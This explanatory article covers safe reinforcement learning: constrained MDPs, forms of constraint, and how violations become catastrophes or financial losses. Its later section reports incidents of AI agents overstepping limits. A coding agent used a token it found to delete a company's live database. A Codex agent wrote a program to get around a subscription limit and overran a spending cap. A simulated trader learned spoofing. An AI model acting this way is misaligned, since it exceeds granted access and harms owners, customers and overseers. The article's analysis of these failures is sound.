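# Constraint violations by deployed reinforcement learning agents: catastrophic failure, financial loss, and whether to shut down, replace or repair

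## What is a constraint violation, and when is an agent deployed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts on a system, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that score well. Many uses also impose limits, called constraints, on what the agent may do or cause. A robot arm must not hit the people who work beside it, a voltage controller must keep the grid within its operating band, and a trading program must not lose more than its owner can afford. An agent that exceeds one of these limits commits a constraint violation. Researchers call the methods for respecting constraints safe reinforcement learning.

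An operator who finds that a running agent is violating a constraint can shut the agent down, replace its model, or keep the model and make it safer in small, tested steps. The least harmful option depends on the violation, and what counts as a violation depends on how the constraint is worded. For example, the same temperature log can show a violation under one wording but not under another.

### Agent, policy and episode

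An agent might run the cooling plant of a data centre. At each step, perhaps once a minute, it reads the *state* of the plant, including server temperatures, computing load and the weather outside. It then picks an *action*, such as a fan speed or a pump setting. The plant responds, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that might record the electricity saved in that minute. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a day of cooling, a drive across town or a single attempt to pick up a cup. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the average total reward per episode.

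Mathematicians call this loop a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of each possible next state depend only on the present state and action. Real plants satisfy this assumption loosely at best. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sensors usually miss the wear on a motor or the deposits in a pipe, so a plant may respond differently to the same action in two situations that look identical to the agent.

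### The constrained Markov decision process

To express a limit, engineers add a second number next to the reward. This *cost* records harm or rule-breaking at each step: in the cooling plant, 1 for every minute above the temperature limit and 0 for every other minute. The *budget* is the largest amount of cost that the constraint allows. With these two additions the model becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999 and which most of the field still uses. For a single cost, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the agent's problem in this way:

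$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the task is to find the policy that maximizes the first expression. At step $t$, the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The reward and cost for that state and action are $r$ and $c$, and the budget is $d$. The sum $\sum$ is over all the steps, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. A system with several limits has several costs, each with its own budget and inequality.

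The remaining symbol, $\gamma$, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards and costs less weight the further they lie in the future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost one hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of its size. Discounting is natural for money but odd for damage such as a burnt-out server. Many algorithms discount cost during training because it makes the mathematics easier to handle, and evaluators then add up the undiscounted cost of each episode.

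### Why cost stays apart from reward

A simpler design would subtract the cost from the reward and leave the agent with one number to maximise. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated test environments for safe reinforcement learning, came with a short argument against this. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. A designer who sets the fine controls the number of collisions only indirectly. In a CMDP, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it.

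Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, go further and show that in some problems no fixed penalty works. In their example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ smaller than 1. The right answer is the largest $x$ that the limit allows. If the limit is replaced by a penalty $k \sin x$ added to the objective, the minimum is always at an endpoint. For any $k$ below 1 it is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. For any $k$ above 1 it is at 0, which respects the limit but gives up all the performance that the limit left available.

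Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it takes repeated training runs. The search that Ramirez and colleagues replicate took seven full runs on a task that required a network to do without half of its parameters. On accountability, they add that lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a budget visibly relaxes a stated requirement.

The evidence favors separate costs less strongly than these arguments suggest. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping its body below a set height. An ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method, in both safety and reward. They object that the right weight varied a great deal from task to task and that nobody knows how to pick it in advance. Ramirez and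 colleagues accept penalties wherever the quantity is a preference and not a requirement. Choosing between the two approaches also presupposes that somebody has stated a limit, but according to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the operators of many plants take the safety constraints for granted and never specify them. The firmest advantage of a separate cost is probably that an auditor can check a log against a written budget, but not against a penalty weight.

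### The forms a constraint can take

The formula above limits an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of constraint. They differ in whether the limit applies to the total or to each step; whether it must hold on average, with a stated probability or with certainty; and whether the threshold is fixed or changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Another form, which comes from finance, limits the cost of the worst runs. Below, $C$ is the total undiscounted cost of one episode.

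The standard CMDP constraint is a limit on *expected total cost*, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. It is popular because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward, so the theory built for one carries over to the other. *SteinGate* (2026) observes a weakness: because the limit applies to the average, an agent can meet it despite a few runs with very high cost if many others have little or none.

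A *chance constraint* limits how often something goes wrong: $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small probability such as 0.05. In its strictest version, the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode must be at most $\delta$. This suits failures that either happen or do not, such as a fall, a crash landing or a bankruptcy. Training on it directly is difficult. Mestres and colleagues found that learning tended to stall, possibly because one pass or fail per episode gives the agent so little information. They instead limited the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never less than the probability of at least one unsafe step. Keeping that expected number at or below $\delta$ therefore guarantees the chance constraint, but it can be far stricter. If a failure typically lasts ten steps, an expected number of 0.05 permits one failed episode in 200,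 while the chance constraint permits one in 20.

*Tail loss*, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) run a trained policy for 100 episodes and average the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. A tail-loss constraint requires this average to stay within the budget. Unlike a chance constraint, which depends only on how many runs are bad, it takes into account how bad they are.

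A *limit at every step* requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ with certainty at each $t$, where $d$ is now the limit for a single step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque on a robot's joint, the distance to the next car and the pressure in a chemical plant as typical cases, since breaking such a limit even once can do irreversible damage. Such a limit is called a hard constraint, as is a limit on the total that must hold in every run.

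The hard form reduces the achievable reward by an amount that depends on the task and can be zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy system with two moves. "Left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right" ends both. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has exactly 5 units of damage. If damage may only *average* 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its expected reward is also 5, but one in six episodes ends with no damage and about 13% end with more than 10.

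### Two controllers, one average

An invented example shows how much the forms can differ. A cooling plant may exceed its temperature limit for an average of 5 minutes a day. Controller A exceeds the limit for 4 minutes every day, while Controller B exceeds it on only one day in 100, for 400 minutes. Both average 4 minutes a day, which is within the allowed average.

| Form of constraint | Rule for the plant | Controller A | Controller B |
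|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | At most 5 minutes a day on average | 4 minutes: met | 4 minutes: met |
| Tail loss | At most 5 minutes on average over the worst 5% of days | 4 minutes: met | 80 minutes: violated |
| Chance constraint | At most 5 minutes on 99.5% of days | All days: met | 99% of days: violated |
| Limit at every step | Never above the temperature limit | Violated daily | Violated one day in 100 |

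The figure of 80 is the average over the five worst days in every hundred, of which one has 400 minutes and four have none. Both controllers sometimes overheat the servers, yet neither violates the first rule. They both violate the last one, even though A's four minutes may never harm a machine.

The percentages in such rules matter as much as their form. B would have passed if the chance constraint had been set at 99% of days. Even at 99.5%, a plant that overheats for ten hours on one day in 250 would pass, though it would fail the tail rule with an average of 48 minutes. A trial can also miss B's bad days. If they fall at random, a 100-day trial has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and B then looks better than A.

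Trained policies can behave like B. In one of the simulated navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming tested, three training runs of constrained policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, averaged a cost of 19 against a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

Published violation figures therefore shouldn't be compared without checking what each one measures. Mestres and colleagues report the share of episodes with at least one unsafe moment. By that measure, A would score 100% and B 1%. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations separately for each constraint, because a single total may not show which one was violated.

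### From simulation to service

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, divide an agent's life into training and deployment and call for safety in both. A car, for example, should not crash while it is learning or afterwards. The boundary between the two stages is not as clear as their names imply, so it helps to distinguish four situations.

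Most agents first learn in simulation, where a violation wastes computing time but hurts nobody. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid robot this way, in ten-second episodes with fifty decisions a second. They randomly varied the ground friction, the pushes on the body and the sensor errors so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real world. The policies then ran on a physical robot without further training.

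Some systems have no adequate simulator. In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues counted data-centre cooling plants among them. An agent for such a system can learn by acting on the real system, where any violations during exploration are real, or from the logs of whatever controlled the system before. Learning from logs is safer during training, but violations tend to be rare in logs, so the agent sees few examples of what it must avoid.

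In the third situation, training is over and the policy runs with its parameters frozen. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe how a robot's observations keep changing its next action during execution while the model stays the same. They write that new parameters need validation before release, and that releasing them does not yet put them in control of any robot. The *policy in service* is the policy that currently runs the real system, and an operator has to judge any update against it. A robot's behaviour can still change while its parameters are frozen, because a robot with a memory can store records or skills and act on them later.

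Finally, a policy can keep learning after it is deployed. If it learns continuously, last month's record of violations describes a policy that no longer exists. A more cautious approach is to retrain in batches. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a cycle in which logs from the old controller train a first policy, logs from that policy train a second after it has run for a while, and so on. The policy is frozen between batches, and each replacement is a new release.

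An agent is deployed once its actions control a real system that people rely on, such as a live plant rather than a test rig, whether or not it is still learning. A deployed policy seldom works alone. A *safety filter* may check each proposed action and block or change those it classifies as unsafe, and a *fallback controller*, which is a simpler, trusted program or a human procedure, may take over when the agent is stopped or overruled. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against relying on the fallback. These additions complicate the count of violations, because a plant with a good filter can log no violations while the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions.

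### Where such agents work

Kushwaha and colleagues list applications in robotics, driving, drones, voltage control, chemical processing, portfolio management and medical treatment. Much of this is research rather than routine service, though *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) includes tests of how well a constrained driving policy transfers to a real autonomous fleet. Developers also train language models partly by reinforcement learning, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers them alongside control systems. A language-model agent's policy chooses its next words, or its next command to a computer, from the text so far, and training has rewarded choices that human raters or automatic checks approved. In a cooling plant, a thermometer can show when the limit is broken, and the time over the limit can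 be counted against a budget in minutes. A language-model agent's limit is often a written instruction not to delete files, or permission to use only one network. Such a limit usually has no cost per step to add up, so somebody has to read the record and judge whether the agent broke it. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap, and Wachi and colleagues mention work on constraints in natural language as well as Safe RLHF, a training method that balances the helpfulness of a model's answers against their harmfulness. Where developers do turn harm into a number, the problem of the fixed fine returns. Ramirez and colleagues describe a model that is required to give no unsafe answers but ends up giving a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness.

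## How does a violation become a catastrophe or a financial loss?

A cooling plant that runs slightly too warm for four minutes violates its constraint, but usually nothing else happens. The argument that operators should worry anyway has five steps. First, some damage is permanent. Second, a budget on average cost still permits rare runs with severe violations. Third, some ways of adding up violations let good episodes cancel bad ones. Fourth, small risks accumulate over many days and many copies of an agent. Fifth, some losses, such as fines, never enter the cost signal. Each step holds only for some systems, and the whole argument is weak for many everyday costs.

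### Damage that later good behaviour cannot repair

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. It can go straight through a crowd in 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys it, or around the crowd in 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and then it earns nothing more.

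The direct route has the better average only if every trip begins with a working robot. Once the total accounts for the trips that a wrecked robot never makes, expected lifetime earnings on the direct route cannot exceed 8,910 points, and the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip. Comparing the routes trip by trip is therefore a mistake here. Agents trained in simulation are often scored this way, because the simulator supplies a new robot at the start of each episode and an agent that destroys its robot loses no more than the rest of one trip.

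Financial losses have a similar effect, because a loss shrinks the stake for every later bet. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, a player starts with a wealth of 100 and repeatedly bets all of it on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so average wealth grows by 5% a round, but one head and one tail together leave the player with 90% of the earlier wealth. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 13,000, while the typical player has about 0.5 left. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment in which PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to play this game. Its policies were less ruinous than betting everything, but they still lost money over time.

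A violation can also come after the harm can no longer be prevented. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a state from which every available action leads to an unsafe one. The catastrophic mistake is the earlier action that led into that state, even though the agent had not yet broken any limit. A car driving too fast on ice may keep a legal distance until a crash is unavoidable, and a cost signal that counts only crashes will still be zero at that point.

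Whether damage is permanent depends partly on what the owner has in reserve. A company with many spare robots can treat the loss of one as an expense, but it can't treat a pedestrian's injury that way, however large its reserves.

### Rare, severe runs within an average

As with Controller B, an average budget permits rare bad days. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that these days can be arbitrarily bad, even under a policy that is optimal for an expected-cost budget. In the proof, the agent incurs a cost of $B/(2\delta)$ with probability $\delta$, where $B$ is the budget. This adds $B/2$ to the average, however small $\delta$ is. With a budget of 5 minutes and a probability of one in a thousand, the agent can overheat the plant for 2,500 minutes and still use only half its budget on average. A chance constraint limits only how often episodes exceed the budget, so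 an agent that has already exceeded it has no reason to stop incurring cost.

Whether the average is the right quantity to limit depends on how damage grows with the length of a violation. If 400 minutes of overheating does exactly a hundred times the damage of four minutes, one long violation is no worse than a hundred short ones, and limiting the average is appropriate. If servers survive four minutes but fail after sixty, the average is the wrong quantity to limit, because one long violation can cause a failure that a hundred short ones would not.

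Standard training methods do little to correct the problem. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the usual penalty depends only on average cost, so it would be the same for Controllers A and B. Many algorithms also rely on a *cost critic*, a learned estimate of the cost that will follow a given state and action. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that some of these estimates rest on little data because they concern rare events. The critic may therefore be least reliable where a mistake would do the most damage.

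Tetteh and Fleming also tried to bring the worst tenth of episodes within the budget. In simulated navigation among many hazards, they tested four kinds of stronger constraint, two of them aimed directly at the worst runs. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 against a budget of 25. In simulated running and walking with a speed limit, several methods met the budget even in the worst tenth and kept most of the reward. They suggest that a policy needs frequent episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In their navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or earned very little. But all the successes were in running and walking and all the failures were in navigation, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

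### Totals in which violations cancel

An operator who adds up a month of results can make violations disappear. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give a simple case. Let $g_k$ measure how far episode $k$ is above its limit, so that a positive value is a violation and a negative value is unused allowance. Over 100 episodes, the odd-numbered ones score $-1$ and the even-numbered ones $+1$. There are two ways to add them up:

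$$\text{net}=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{100} g_k\Big]_+=0\qquad\qquad \text{without cancellation}=\sum_{k=1}^{100}[g_k]_+=50$$

The symbol $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The net violation is zero, although the agent broke its limit in half of the episodes.

The difference affects what mathematicians have proved about learning algorithms. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) observes that a ceiling on the total without cancellation is also a ceiling on the net total, but the reverse does not hold. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) found that the known guarantees for algorithms that adjust a penalty on cost as they learn still allowed cancellation, which the paper does not consider safe in practice. It proved a stricter guarantee for a new algorithm. Under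 this guarantee, total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes lead to ten times the violation, even though the rate per episode falls. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) adds that a guarantee with cancellation covers only the final policy, a mixture of those tried along the way, and offers no protection during learning.

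Letting good days cancel out bad ones is harmless when the quantity can carry over, as when an agent uses less than its energy allowance on Monday and leaves more for Tuesday. But if a robot hits someone, having kept well clear of people the day before does not reduce the harm.

### Small risks over many days and many sites

The following figures are invented. A cooling agent saves its owner $2,000 a day compared with the fallback controller. It violates its temperature limit on one day in 50, and each violation costs $5,000. One violation in 200 also causes an outage that costs $4 million.

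| One site | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Saving over the fallback controller | $2,000 | $730,000 |
| Ordinary cost of violations | $100 | $36,500 |
| Expected cost of outages | $400 | $146,000 |
| Expected net gain | $1,500 | $547,500 |

The expected loss is $500 a day, a quarter of the saving, so the agent looks profitable. The chance of an outage on any one day is $p = 1/10{,}000$. The chance of at least one over $n$ days is $1-(1-p)^n$, or about 3.6% over a year. If the owner runs the agent at ten sites and their outages are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%.

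A large company could reasonably accept that risk and continue, because the expected gain also grows with the number of sites, to about $5.5 million a year for ten. By contrast, a company with a single plant has a 69% chance of going ten years without an outage, but one outage would wipe out nearly six years of savings.

Copies of the same policy may not fail independently, because a heatwave or a flaw in the policy can affect all ten plants at once. The expected loss doesn't change, but in the extreme case where the sites always fail together, the owner has a 3.6% chance each year of losing $40 million. Copies can also share what they learn. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* proposes a common database of catastrophic mistakes, so that no agent in a fleet repeats what another has done, though this can't prevent the first accident. The method was tested in a small grid world,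 and its exact lookup fails in continuous settings, where an agent almost never meets the same state twice.

The least certain number in the example is the rate of one outage per 200 violations. At one outage per 42 violations, the agent would only break even, and at one per 20 it would lose about $2,100 a day. With about seven violations a year, a single plant would need some 17 years without an outage before its owner could use the plant's own records to rule out the break-even rate with 95% confidence. The owner would therefore have to estimate the rate from other sources, such as equipment tests or the records of similar plants.

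### Losses outside the cost signal

Everything so far assumes that harm eventually appears as a cost, but harm from market manipulation may not. *Spoofing*, which US law forbids, means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade. The orders give an impression of demand, other traders raise their bids, and the spoofer sells to them at the higher price.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, placed a learning agent in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other automated traders and rewarded it only for profit. When the agent could only buy, sell or wait, it made about $400 a day on average. Byrd then let it place and cancel standing orders as well. It learned to spoof without being told to, and its average profit rose to between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its orders.

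A budget would not have prevented this, because the simulation contained no cost to limit. Each order was acceptable on its own, but the sequence was manipulative. A real firm's penalty would come from a regulator, possibly years later. Byrd notes that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. He cites them to show that regulators punish spoofing, not as examples of learning agents.

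Adding the fine to the reward might not help. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fine of $920 million that arrives 3,000 steps later counts for less than a hundredth of a cent when the agent chooses its action. A fast trading agent could take that many steps in an afternoon.

Byrd instead trained a detector on examples of spoofing and steered the agent away from sequences that resembled them. The agent then made about $20,000 to $22,000 a day, with low detector scores. But the traders who relied on the order book still lost about $84,000 each on an average day, compared with less than $1,800 when the agent could not cancel orders. This suggests the agent may have kept some manipulative behaviour the detector missed. Byrd warns that the method can inhibit only behaviour the detector recognises.

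The legal risk is uncertain despite the size of the settlement, because the offence depends on intent and the Commission's guidance excludes reckless trading. Byrd therefore thinks that unintended spoofing by an agent may not currently count as a violation, although the other traders lose money either way.

### When a violation is an ordinary expense

Many costs, such as motor wear, battery drain and an occasional late delivery, have none of these features. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, assume that the reward already includes all damage. They observe that damage in finance is typically lost money, while robotics and driving can also involve direct harm to people and machines. If a loss is purely financial and the accounts are complete, there is little reason to separate it from the reward. There is also no need to choose a penalty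 weight, because losses and gains are both measured in dollars and can be subtracted directly.

Even where a separate limit makes sense, its exact level may be negotiable. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe *budgeted* Markov decision processes, in which the agent learns how to act at each possible budget and the user chooses a level after seeing how much reward the agent would earn at each. They consider this closer to common practice because real limits may not be absolute, and a small violation may be worth a large gain. For example, a cooling plant might save a lot of electricity by running half a degree warmer for ten minutes a day.

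Insisting on zero violations can also make an agent useless. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues for strict limits in dangerous settings but reports that existing methods often fail when no violations are allowed. Some still violate the limit, and others become so cautious that they barely perform the task.

### The multiplier as a price

To choose a budget, an operator needs to know what a little more of it would be worth. The *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$, can answer that question. Many training methods replace the constrained problem with a single quantity for the agent to maximise:

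$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$, $d$ is the cost budget, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an update rule in which $\lambda$ rises while cost exceeds the budget, falls while cost is below it, and never drops below zero.

If the process settles on the best policy, $\lambda$ is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. If a sixth minute of permitted overheating per day would save the plant another $300, $\lambda$ is about $300 a minute. The budget is too tight if that minute does only $100 of damage, and too loose if it does $1,000. When the agent has budget to spare, $\lambda$ is zero.

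Such a price exists under fairly mild conditions if the limit applies to an average. The agent can then mix two policies, using one on some days and the other on the rest, to reach any average between theirs. Mathematicians also usually require that at least one policy keep its cost strictly below the budget, a requirement called Slater's condition.

Without mixing choices across runs, a fixed penalty may not enforce the limit. In the earlier example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task was to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a limit of 0.6, the lowest achievable $\cos x$ is 0.8, and loosening the limit a little lowers it at a rate of 0.75 per unit. But an agent given a penalty of 0.75 per unit of $\sin x$ will choose $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1. If the agent instead chooses $\pi/2$ in 60% of runs and 0 in the others, the average of $\sin x$ is exactly 0.6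 and the average of $\cos x$ falls to 0.4. A penalty of 1 per unit is consistent with this mix because it makes the two choices equally good. However, the agent then breaks the limit in 60% of its runs, so a suitable penalty exists in this problem only if the owner accepts those violations.

When the budget is zero, Slater's condition fails, because cost is never negative and so no policy can keep it strictly below zero. Either no finite multiplier keeps the agent at zero cost, or every multiplier above some level does so equally well. In both cases, the multiplier can't be used to value a violation. For limits that apply at every step, Wei and colleagues argue that the usual multiplier is unsuitable because it falls after safe steps, which lets them offset unsafe ones. Their algorithm uses a penalty that never falls.

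An operator also shouldn't rely on the Lagrange multiplier's value from the middle of a training run. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) shows that the multiplier and the constraint cost tend to oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. According to *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the multiplier can also grow very large early in training, before the agent has learned to meet the limit, which can make learning unstable.

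Even a settled multiplier measures what the owner gains from a looser budget, not how much harm a violation does. In the invented cooling plant, a violation costs $25,000 on average: $5,000 immediately and $20,000 as its share of the cost of a possible outage. If the cost signal counts only minutes above the limit, the owner has to get the $20,000 figure from another source.

### Which costs need a hard constraint

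Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive cost budget suits wear or battery use, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They formally require the probability of any cost at any time to be zero. Since cost cannot be negative, this is the same as requiring an expected cost of zero.

The five steps suggest a more detailed test. A cost can have a positive budget if later gains can make up for the damage, the owner could survive the worst plausible run, the harm appears in the cost signal soon enough for somebody to act, and the people who bear the harm have agreed to the trade. A cost that fails any of these conditions needs a hard constraint.

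Battery use normally passes this test, but a collision with a person fails it regardless of the average. Spoofing fails because the penalty comes late and other traders bear the loss. One crude hard constraint against spoofing is to remove the agent's ability to cancel orders. In Byrd's simulation, this eliminated the spoofing and nearly all of the profit.

The cooling agent can have a budget of minutes above the normal working temperature, but it also needs a hard constraint below the temperature at which servers start to fail, set low enough that the plant can still cool down in time. A record without outages is weak evidence that this constraint will hold. To show with 95% confidence that outages are rarer than one day in 10,000, the owner would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years at a single site. The owner therefore has to rely mainly on the physics of the plant, or on a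 safety filter that engineers can check separately from the policy.

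## What losses have been recorded?

Public accounts of losses from reinforcement learning controllers in factories, power grids and vehicles appear scarce. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, suffered the best-documented loss from an automated system that exceeded a limit, but its software did not learn. The widely reported cases of 2026 involve language-model agents. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, but that alone does not show that the training caused the harm.

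### A losing trade and a broken limit

News reports of losses by AI trading agents are of little use for identifying constraint violations unless they also give the agent's position limit and the positions it held. An agent that stays within its limit can still lose money by buying shares just before they fall, which is a normal risk of trading. An agent can also violate its constraint and make a profit, for example by buying ten times as many shares as its owner allows and selling them at a higher price.

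Knight Capital had a limit and still suffered a loss, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight's staff had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the eighth server ran a function that the firm had abandoned years earlier. The function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and another $3.15 billion that it had sold short. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

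Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no automatic control enforced it, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The Commission fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the trading loss, for lacking the risk controls that its rules require of brokers with direct access to the market.

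The loss was about $10 million per minute of trading, so a limit that depends on a person noticing a number on a screen offers little protection. The case isn't evidence about reinforcement learning, because the router followed fixed instructions, but such a limit would also offer little protection against a learned policy that can act as fast.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS, a company in Texas, makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *‘No warning, no confirmation’* in The Indian Express, the agent was doing a routine task when it found that its credentials did not match. It then used an access token stored elsewhere in the system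 to run a deletion command. The system did not ask for confirmation, and the token's permissions were unrestricted.

The agent's safety rules were written instructions, which Crane described as advisory. He argued that the real safeguards have to be built into the infrastructure. He also published the agent's explanation, which included a list of the rules it had violated and a statement that it had guessed. This explanation is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake whether or not the account matches what produced the command. A log of the command and the token would be better evidence, since it would at least record what happened.

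Reports conflict on how much data survived. International Business Times UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* describes more than 30 hours of disruption and no usable backup. The Indian Express also says the agent erased all the backups, but reports that PocketOS had restored a partial backup with significant gaps remaining. Both accounts could be true if the company found an older copy after Crane's first post, though neither outlet explains the difference. Both outlets rely mainly on Crane, so their agreement on the nine seconds is not independent confirmation.

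Neither article gives a monetary figure for the loss. PocketOS's customers, who could not look up recent reservations or customer records, bore part of it. Some of the people harmed had no say in how the agent was set up, as with the spoofing agent in Byrd's simulation.

It is also unclear how much the model is to blame. International Business Times UK mentions commentators who thought user error could not be ruled out. A faulty script with the same token could have deleted the same database, although a script would not normally search for a token. The model chose to use the token, but the extent of the damage depended on the access the token gave.

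### Bills that agents ran up

Some losses have a precise dollar figure because the agent spent the money itself. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, which Help Net Security had covered. An unnamed global financial-services provider used an agent to correct errors in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then retried the correction repeatedly, making more than 15,000 paid calls to outside services in under an hour, which cost about $50,000.

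That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. Churchill mentions no spending limit that the agent broke, and he blames the provider for never defining how far the agent could go. In the terms of a constrained Markov decision process, the agent had a cost, but no budget limited it. The case is therefore a financial loss without a clear constraint violation. Churchill suggests checking each call against a ceiling before it goes out. A ceiling of 200 calls would have stopped the agent after it had spent about $670.

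The $50,000 does not include the cost of the live business transactions that the agent disrupted, which the account does not give. The agent could disrupt them because it had permission to write to the billing databases as well as read them. Churchill's company runs agents and offers related tools, so he has a commercial interest in the lesson he draws. Because the provider is anonymous, outsiders can't check the figures against its financial records.

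*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of coding agents, reports a much slower loss. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a small development database on Microsoft's cloud service. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and duplicated existing services. Six months later the developer received a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. Checking the account monthly would have limited this loss to about $400, but it would not have reduced the financial-services provider's loss, because that agent spent the $50,000 in less than an hour.

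A stated spending limit may not prevent overspending. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached the limit of a subscription and then wrote a program that used paid access instead. The user puts the cost at about $453 in one day. The organisation had a $600 spending limit, alerts at 80% and 100% of it, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic card payments, yet the July total was $812.47, about 35% over the limit. The agent also used a second company's paid service, but the user could not separate the agent's share of that bill from ordinary use. This is one customer's account of a billing dispute, but the budget is clearer than in any of the other cases.

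InfoQ (2026) explains that controls based on a cloud budget can fail because they work only when the provider adds up the charges, after the agent has spent the money. Alerts tied to particular commands, such as starting a new machine, work at the time of the action. InfoQ's example is the DN42 incident, which produced a cloud bill of at least $10,000. It traces the bill to a single credential with unrestricted rights to set up machines and no spending limit. If the credential had lacked permission for expensive machines, the cloud provider would have refused the request.

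None of these accounts links the spending to a reward used in training. The models were probably trained partly with reinforcement learning, but an ordinary program with a badly written retry loop could also have made 15,000 calls. The accounts are better evidence of what happens when an agent can spend without an enforced limit than of how reinforcement learning affects agents.

### The cost of an investigation

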